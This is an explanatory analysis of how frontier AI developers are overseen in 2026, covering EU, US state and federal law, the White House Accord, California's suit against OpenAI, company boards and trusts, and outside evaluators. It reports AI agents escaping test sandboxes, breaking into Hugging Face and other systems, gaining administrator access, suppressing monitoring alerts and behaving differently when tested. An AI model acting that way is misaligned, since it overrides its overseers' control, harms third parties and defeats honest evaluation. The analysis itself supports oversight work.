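The AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have had to document how they built them. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for "systemic risk", reduce that risk, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model normally falls into this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

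The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now ask a developer for documents, and if the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also order an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientists. The developer has to give the evaluators access, which can include the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

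These evaluations meet the strict test of external oversight because the developer cannot choose the experts or abolish the Commission. The everyday checks are weaker. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and the code lets them choose their own outside evaluators.

The Act mostly exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. The Commission may therefore have little authority over the kind of incident that has caused the most alarm, such as the one in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of experimental models.

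### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

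The law defines a reportable incident narrowly. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if the loss of control kills or injures someone or the incident fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An AI agent could therefore break into another company's servers without its developer having to tell the state.

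New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office to supervise developers within the Department of Financial Services, which already oversees banks and insurers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal bill, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws as a closely related statute on frontier safety.

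Two bills in California's 2025–26 legislative session dealt with AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813 originally proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would then have some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report an auditor's misconduct. The register would let future clients and regulators see an auditor's history, though a developer could still choose a lenient auditor.

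### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan is a bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company's duties would grow with its size. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 calculations to train a model would have to publish a safety report on it and tell the Commerce Department about a critical incident within 72 hours. Loss of control would count as critical even if nobody was hurt. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. A "very large" developer, with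 revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework. The IVO would judge whether the framework was good enough, a question that inspectors general tend to neglect.

The IVO would report at least every six months, and each report would start a timetable:

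1. The IVO sends the report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.
2. Within 14 days the developer tells the IVO how it will correct any faults.
3. Within another seven days the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

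If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Trahan's office says that the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and that no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

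Developers would choose and pay both the auditor and the IVO, which creates the same conflict of interest as in company audits. The bill limits this conflict by barring auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or charging a fee that depends on the result. The department would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the IVO had found the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. The department could order an extra assessment to check the IVO's findings, much like the repeated pollution readings in Gujarat, but it would not have to repeat any set share of assessments.

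Another clause weakens these limits. If a catastrophe occurred, nobody could sue a licensed IVO that had assessed the model, except over a death or serious injury that the IVO had caused through wilful misconduct, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, one lawsuit could bankrupt a small verifier, and few would enter the business. But the protection would also remove a possible source of compensation for victims, and a careless verifier would risk only its licence.

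The safety standard is also open to argument. Mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $100 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion, but most people would probably consider that chance far too high. The benefits might also go to the company's customers and shareholders while other people bore the risk. Under the bill, each IVO proposes its own methods for weighing benefits against risk, subject to the department's approval, so two honest IVOs could reach very different answers.

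The text is unclear about how much of the annual compliance audit the government would see, though a committee could easily fix this. One clause gives the department a redacted copy, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted version of anything it has redacted.

The president would have a lot of control over the system. The Secretary of Commerce, whom he can dismiss, would appoint the official who licenses IVOs and would decide alone whether to issue an emergency order. *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves little room to protect these officials from dismissal, but Congress could at least require the Senate to confirm the licensing official. The bill gives one task to a body outside the president's control, the Government Accountability Office, which would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry.

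In early December the FRONTIER Act was still a bill. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, when a Democratic majority takes over the House, according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026). The new majority may be more willing to regulate AI companies, but someone would have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump could veto it. Even if it became law in January 2027, the licensing rules would not be due until July, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. The first IVO might therefore not start work until the second half of 2028.

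### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Another proposal is a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public must join and pay its fees. FINRA inspects them and can fine or expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. An AI version could pay engineers more than the civil service does and update its rules faster than a legislature could.

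A body like FINRA for frontier AI would have only a handful of members, whereas FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. If one of six members threatened to withhold its fees or cooperation, the body would find it hard to resist. Competitors that agreed to delay a product might also break competition law unless a statute allowed the agreement. Because of these problems, the body would probably need compulsory membership and oversight by a government agency, so it could not replace legislation.

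FINRA's history also shows the risk of defining such a body's authority too narrowly. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, partly because he ran the fraud through an advisory business they did not oversee. An AI standards body that could examine only released models would have missed the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

In 2024 a US federal appeals court stopped FINRA, a private regulator, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision, because giving a private body the final word on such a penalty was probably unconstitutional. A private AI regulator would face the same limit if it tried to stop a member from releasing a model.

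### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Under the accord, each company sets up internal controls on its models, forms an internal team to monitor them, hires an external auditor, and has a committee of its board review the results.

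The accord does not define "independent". A company could hire an auditor that already earns large fees from it, or fill the committee with directors close to the chief executive, and still claim to have kept its promise. The accord also has no penalty for breaking a promise.

At first the companies had no deadlines either. CNA (2026) reports that on 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX representing xAI, and set some:

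- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways".
- **By 31 January 2027**, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance.

This is progress, because outsiders can now see whether a company has met a deadline. But the companies have four weeks to choose auditors, who will start work up to a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. A board committee that meets in mid-January could be reviewing compliance with standards that its company has not yet written. Each company also sets its own standards, so a good audit report on one company may mean less than a mediocre report on another.

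Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord's framework into binding regulation. That possibility may encourage the companies to keep their promises, but only as long as they believe regulation could follow. They have some reason to doubt it, since the vice president used the signing to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

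### Pressure on the governments that would regulate

The Trump administration has not published its framework for testing frontier models. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed test of whether a model can help make biological weapons could be a guide to making them. But the government could publish who does the testing, how a model passes and what happens if it fails. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether a favoured company received an easier test.

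The administration and its allies in Congress have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws more narrowly. Trahan's office says states could no longer impose their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, and names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States would keep laws that apply to everyone, laws that protect children, and rules on how people use AI.

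Developers have a reasonable case for a single national law. A company cannot easily train one model for Illinois and another for New York, so the strictest state ends up setting rules for people who never elected its legislature. Separate audits of the same framework for three states would also be wasteful, especially with so few people qualified to do them.

An administration could take over this authority and then not use it. The bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general receive the reports and sue developers for the federal penalties. But the state's case would have to stop if the US Attorney General brought a case over the same violation, so a lenient federal settlement could end a stricter state case.

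States have financial reasons to be lenient with AI companies. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in venture capital linked to the industry in 2026, about 90 percent of all venture capital in the country. Half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. This gives California a financial interest in both companies' success, and it has no general right to inspect their laboratories.

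The federal government also relies on developers for information. In its statement on the 3 December meeting, the White House repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may be correct, but the public cannot tell how much officials checked it independently of those companies.

### California's suit against OpenAI

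On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The case tests how much a state can achieve with laws that apply to any business. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

The unfair competition claim depends largely on OpenAI's public assurances that it tested experimental models in secure environments, known as sandboxes, and monitored them closely. The state calls these assurances misleading. It alleges that in the weeks before the July attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If this is right, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would not have helped during the attack, which lasted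 about two and a half days, because the 72 hours would have started only when OpenAI learned of it.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In another case the state describes, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's systems.

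In its nuisance claim, the state asks the court to find that unsafe testing endangers the community and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that promoted lead paint for homes although they knew it was dangerous. But in 2021 a California judge rejected a nuisance claim by local governments against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI can argue that its testing is meant to make models safer, and that most of the harm the state describes has not happened.

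The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from unlawful ones. It also wants OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group to each pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each company, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. On that basis, an appeals court in 2022 upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants.

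OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July and the safeguards it had strengthened. He has a point that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests, but this is a better argument for investigating Anthropic as well than for leaving OpenAI alone.

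The dispute over documents may matter as much as the claims. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. Whichever account is right, the state has spent months and gone to court seeking records that an NRC inspector could demand to see the same day.

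Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". He also thinks a judge could order better monitoring of agents. Myrow adds that the public might see little if the two sides settled first. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide inquiry that could take years, and 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack.

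The suit could also make developers less open. OpenAI reported in October that some of its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cites both disclosures against the company. Competitors' lawyers may now advise them to publish less. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by making incident reports compulsory and confidential. Because the public could not read the reports, it would have to trust the Commerce Department to act on them.

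### Jurisdiction outside the United States

California has an advantage in overseeing OpenAI because the company's headquarters, and presumably many of its engineers and records, are in San Francisco. Other governments need another way to reach the company. The complaint against OpenAI alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. Myrow describes one of the sites as a health statistics portal.

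Australia is the injured party, and its inquiry into OpenAI can ask officials what the agents took and how they got in. Establishing why the agents did so will be much harder, because the evidence is on OpenAI's computers. An Australian order to hand over those records would have little force in California without an American court's help. Australia can ask the US government for assistance under a 1997 treaty, but the treaty covers only criminal matters. An inquiry without a criminal suspect may have to rely on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation, or on whatever the California case makes public.

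The EU has dealt with this problem by regulating access to its market. An American developer that wants to offer a model in Europe has to accept the Commission's powers over it, wherever it trained the model. If it refuses, it loses a market of about 450 million people. Australia could pass a similar law, but its market is less than a tenth as large, so a developer might be more willing to leave. Smaller countries would probably get further by sharing the results of inspections with larger ones. A government acting alone also has little leverage over a developer that publishes its model's files and has no staff or sales in the country, because the developer has little to lose there.

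### Voluntary arrangements or statutes

The best argument for voluntary arrangements is speed. The companies signed the White House Accord in September and are due to have auditors in place by the end of December, while the FRONTIER Act's verifiers might not start until 2028. A pledge is also easier to correct than a law. Nobody yet knows which safety tests work, and a law requiring today's tests might force companies to keep running them after they had become useless.

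Pledges can also have some legal force. California is suing OpenAI partly because the company allegedly broke its promises, and a company that signs the accord and then ignores it may face a similar claim. However, this gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, such as that they "will aim to have" a committee meeting, which would be hard to enforce.

The argument for a statute is that a company can leave a voluntary arrangement when complying would hurt its business, which is also when oversight matters most. A developer that is falling behind a competitor will be tempted to release a model before its auditor has finished. A pledge also does not bind companies that never signed it, or give an auditor the right to see documents that a company wants to withhold.

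A weak statute can be worse than none if it replaces stronger laws. This is the main danger in the FRONTIER Act, which would override state laws on the assumption that the Commerce Department will issue rules and license enough IVOs to assess every very large developer. Congress could reduce the risk by keeping state laws in force until the department had done both.

Legislators can also allow for what they do not know. A statute can leave technical standards to a body that can revise them each year, rather than prescribe particular safety tests. It can also require developers to keep records, let inspectors in and report every loss of control. These duties depend much less on the state of the science, and the accord includes none of them.

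## Oversight inside AI companies: boards, trusts and internal audit

Laws on frontier AI leave much of the daily checking to the developers, and the White House Accord relies on committees of their boards. A board committee can see more and act sooner than an outside regulator. But it can stop a release only if it has the formal power to do so and the managers it overrules cannot replace its members.

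### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that develops OpenAI's models. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release. The rest of the board chooses the committee's members. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board.

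In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, joined the Foundation's board and the committee. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. The committee therefore has at least one member willing to criticise the company publicly.

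The same report describes the committee as having the final say on releases, including that of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's published safety framework gives managers a larger role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as making OpenAI's leadership responsible for final decisions. A Safety Advisory Group advises the leadership, which can also decide without it. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. These accounts are compatible, but under the framework a release goes ahead unless the board steps in. There is no public sign that the committee has ever overruled management.

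Money and overlapping membership also limit the Foundation's independence. Most of its wealth is its stake in the company, which was about 26 percent of the company in October 2025, so a long delay to a product could reduce the Foundation's own wealth. When the new structure took effect, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, sat on both.

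The nonprofit's board overruled management once, before the restructuring. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it could not have kept the company running if the staff had left.

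### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined the trust in 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

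The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to replace directors until the board was willing to dismiss him. This could work in a long dispute over the company's direction, but it is too slow for a dispute over a model due for release next week. Under Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, the trustees received the safety reports behind release decisions, but the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy made those decisions.

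The Trust's share carries no right to dividends, so the money for any staff or advisers must come from elsewhere, presumably Anthropic. There is no public sign that the Trust has removed a director or overruled management.

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Its seven co-founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company in which each has one vote (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), so they can choose the directors whom the Trust does not. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentator's reading of the share prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If this reading is right, the founders can override the body that is supposed to check them whenever their staff agree.

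The founders' votes protect Anthropic from investors who might want it to release models faster. But this makes the company safer only if the founders are more cautious than the investors.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because the Trust controls a majority of board seats, stock exchange rules don't require the committee that nominates directors to be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

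### Google and Meta

It is harder to tell who could stop a model at Google. Version 2.0 of the safety framework from Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, named three internal councils that could review decisions. Stelling and colleagues point out that version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still do the same work, but outsiders can no longer see which of them is responsible.

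Meta's framework describes a leadership team that makes release decisions. Meta commits to stopping development if it cannot reduce a catastrophic risk enough, but only when its model would "uniquely enable" the harm. If a competitor's model could already enable the same harm, this commitment might not apply.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta both pay their directors, and their founders can largely decide who those directors are. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent at Meta. Directors on a risk committee can question managers and ask for reports, but they would find it hard to block a model the founders wanted to release. Neither board is known to have publicly overruled management on a model release.

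In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission limited this kind of control at Meta, then called Facebook, when it settled a privacy case against the company. The settlement required a privacy committee of independent directors, chosen by an independent nominating committee and removable only by a supermajority. Lawmakers could require the same protection for a committee on AI safety. The committee would still be part of the company, but the chief executive could not dismiss its members for opposing a decision.

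### Scoring the published frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI compared the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

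The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent respectively, and its average of 34 percent was the highest overall score. The median company scored 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting each other's practices.

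These are the scores for governance and the parts of it that bear most on independent oversight:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance overall | 49% | 35% | 15% | 12% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
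| External audit or review | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% |

The scores measure only what companies wrote. Meta scored zero on internal audit because its AI framework does not mention it, although Meta has internal auditors for other purposes. Companies can also do less than their frameworks promise. xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document that people expected based on its framework. The study also gives credit for having a process without judging its quality, so OpenAI's 90 percent score for its board committee is little evidence of how hard the committee questions managers.

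Scoring also involves judgement. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati firm G42, which came third in the study. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check G42's.

Several of these arrangements have changed since the study, which used Anthropic's policy of May 2025. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, and its new board committee might now earn it a higher score on that criterion. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

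### How internal audit would work

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check whether a company's controls work and report to its board. Unlike inspectors general, they have no duty to report to anyone outside the company. Most large listed companies have internal auditors, but these auditors rarely examine the risks of advanced AI. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how they could do so.

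A chief audit executive would run internal audit, rank the company's risks and propose a yearly plan for the board to approve. The auditors would then test the chosen controls, report the results to the board, and check later whether managers had fixed the faults. The board should also decide on the chief auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal, to keep managers from punishing the auditor for a critical report.

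Gomez and colleagues divide the possible subjects into three levels:

- **The model:** whether tests reveal its dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards resist attack. These audits need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly.
- **The systems around it:** whether the company can detect misuse, protect the model from theft and respond to an incident. Ordinary computer security auditors can do much of this work.
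- **Governance:** whether the right people made each decision with the right information. This is the cheapest kind of audit, but good paperwork can hide technical failures.

Their example of the last problem is the credit-reporting company Equifax. It had documented procedures for handling security risks but left a known flaw unfixed, which hackers exploited in 2017.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows why an AI developer would need more than one kind of audit. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A governance audit might have found that OpenAI had a rule for reporting unusual activity. A systems audit could have tested the rule by staging a harmless breach and measuring how long the warning took to reach someone who could stop the agents.

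Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief auditor who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. Employees know the systems and can handle secrets more safely, while outsiders add expertise and credibility. Safety engineers who move into audit should wait before reviewing controls they helped to build. Specialists' conclusions are less certain, however, when they cannot see the most sensitive files. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions rather than on the underlying evidence.

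Yearly audits, the usual practice, may be too slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, and a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to half that time. They suggest reviewing governance yearly and the riskiest technical controls more often, especially after an incident. More frequent audits would take safety staff away from their own work, so a company could not audit everything that often.

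Internal auditors also cannot stop a release. They can tell the board that a safeguard has failed, but it is up to the board to act. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for checking their risk management and report the results to the board. This would ensure that auditors' findings reach the board, though the board might not be receptive to them.

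### Who can say no, and who can remove them?

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that control requires someone who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time. They ask every developer to state publicly who inside it can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. A proper answer would include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. If nobody has used or tested the stop, the developer should say so.

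Another test of independence is who can fire the overseer and who pays the overseer's pension. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board can replace the safety committee's members. At Anthropic, the founders and employees may be able to override the Trust. At Google and Meta, the founders can outvote other shareholders in board elections. None of these bodies has secure funding from outside its company.

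Three of the paper's authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in persuading companies to record more decisions. They also concede that none of the theory they cite proves that their proposals would work. But the paper's questions are useful even without the proposals, because a company can answer them without revealing how its models work.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence that a developer can restrain itself. OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September 2026, citing concerns raised by its researchers. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The company postponed the planned release while its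 competitors continued to sell their models.

This meets the paper's standard because someone has used the stop and the date is known. But OpenAI did not say who made the decision, and neither Beaumont nor CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* credits the Safety and Security Committee. If managers made it, they could also reverse it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, called the delay a good decision in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She also asked whether the public could trust any of these companies to weigh the risks properly with "a competitor breathing down their neck".

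Researchers who raise such concerns also have little protection. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they had acted within their jobs and that their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. The public evidence does not settle the dispute. The letter's request for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations is reasonable either way, because staff who don't know what could get them dismissed are likely to say less.

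Anthropic's change of policy is evidence on the other side. Its 2025 policy committed it to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, though it could lower its required safeguards if a competitor had a similarly dangerous model without them. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to unilateral pauses. Under the old policy, the board had to approve changes and the company had to consult the Trust, but there is no public sign that either objected.

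Anthropic published long explanations for the change, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained changes by other companies. A serious argument for the change is that a developer that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor without making anyone safer. But a pledge that depends on competitors' actions weakens as competition intensifies, and if every developer adopts the same condition, each can wait for another to stop first.

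Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers sign a contract giving an outsider the power to stop certain training runs and releases, to take effect only once enough developers have signed. Until then, each developer could publish how many decisions its internal bodies had challenged and how many had changed as a result. This would reveal more than the number of releases stopped, since a committee that persuades managers to fix a model early may never need to block its release.

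The count should also cover decisions made long before a release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when nobody was asking a board to approve a product. A committee that meets every few months could not have stopped them, but it could have required beforehand that a named engineer be on duty throughout the test with the authority to shut the agents down.

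## Outside evaluators at AI companies

A board committee mostly learns about a model from the managers who want to release it. Outside evaluators can test the model and read the records themselves, but only as far as the company allows. Many have had only a week or two with a nearly finished model and access to little else. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, who work within a company for a period and can use its internal systems.

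### What an evaluator needs to see

Suppose a developer claims that its new model never tries to disable the software that monitors it. An evaluator could test this by giving the finished model tasks that would be easier with the monitoring switched off. If the model didn't try to disable the monitoring, that would be weak evidence for the claim, because models can behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists this behavior among the findings of Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI.

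The evaluator therefore also needs checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, to find out when a behaviour first appeared. Training data and records show what the developer rewarded. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, argues that only such records can show whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to shutdown. Logs from the company's internal use show how the model behaved outside tests.

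Some of the evidence evaluators need is about how the company operates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every copy of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Evaluators need to interview employees about these procedures because staff may not follow them as written. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees also "tell you what you're missing".

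Evaluators also need computing power and time, but have often had very little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, published in the newsletter miclchen, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before the model's launch in September 2025, and that SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, spent eight days on GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

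Finally, evaluators need the freedom to publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could take it into account, but they could not tell what an earlier draft had contained.

### Four levels of assurance

A company can call a review "independent" whether the reviewers spent two days with a chatbot or a year with the company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible. The table applies them to the claim about monitoring.

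| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor could say | What would remain open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and looks mainly at one system | The model did not disable the monitoring in these tests | Whether it did so elsewhere in the company | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more internal information, relies less on the company's word and examines more of the company | The records and interviews we examined also support the claim | Whether the company hid contrary evidence | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
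| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of systems and procedures | The claim holds across the company, on few assumptions | Whether a determined company deceived the auditor | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | The company did not hide evidence that would change the conclusion | Whether the model will behave differently after the next update | Not yet feasible |

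Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want auditors at every level to assess a company's overall practices as well as its models, and to choose their own measures instead of only confirming results the company has selected.

Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business and influence if developers followed its advice. But the paper calls for a body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. A more practical objection is that audits need the company's cooperation at every level that is currently feasible. An AAL-2 auditor relies less on the company's word but still has to ask it for the files.

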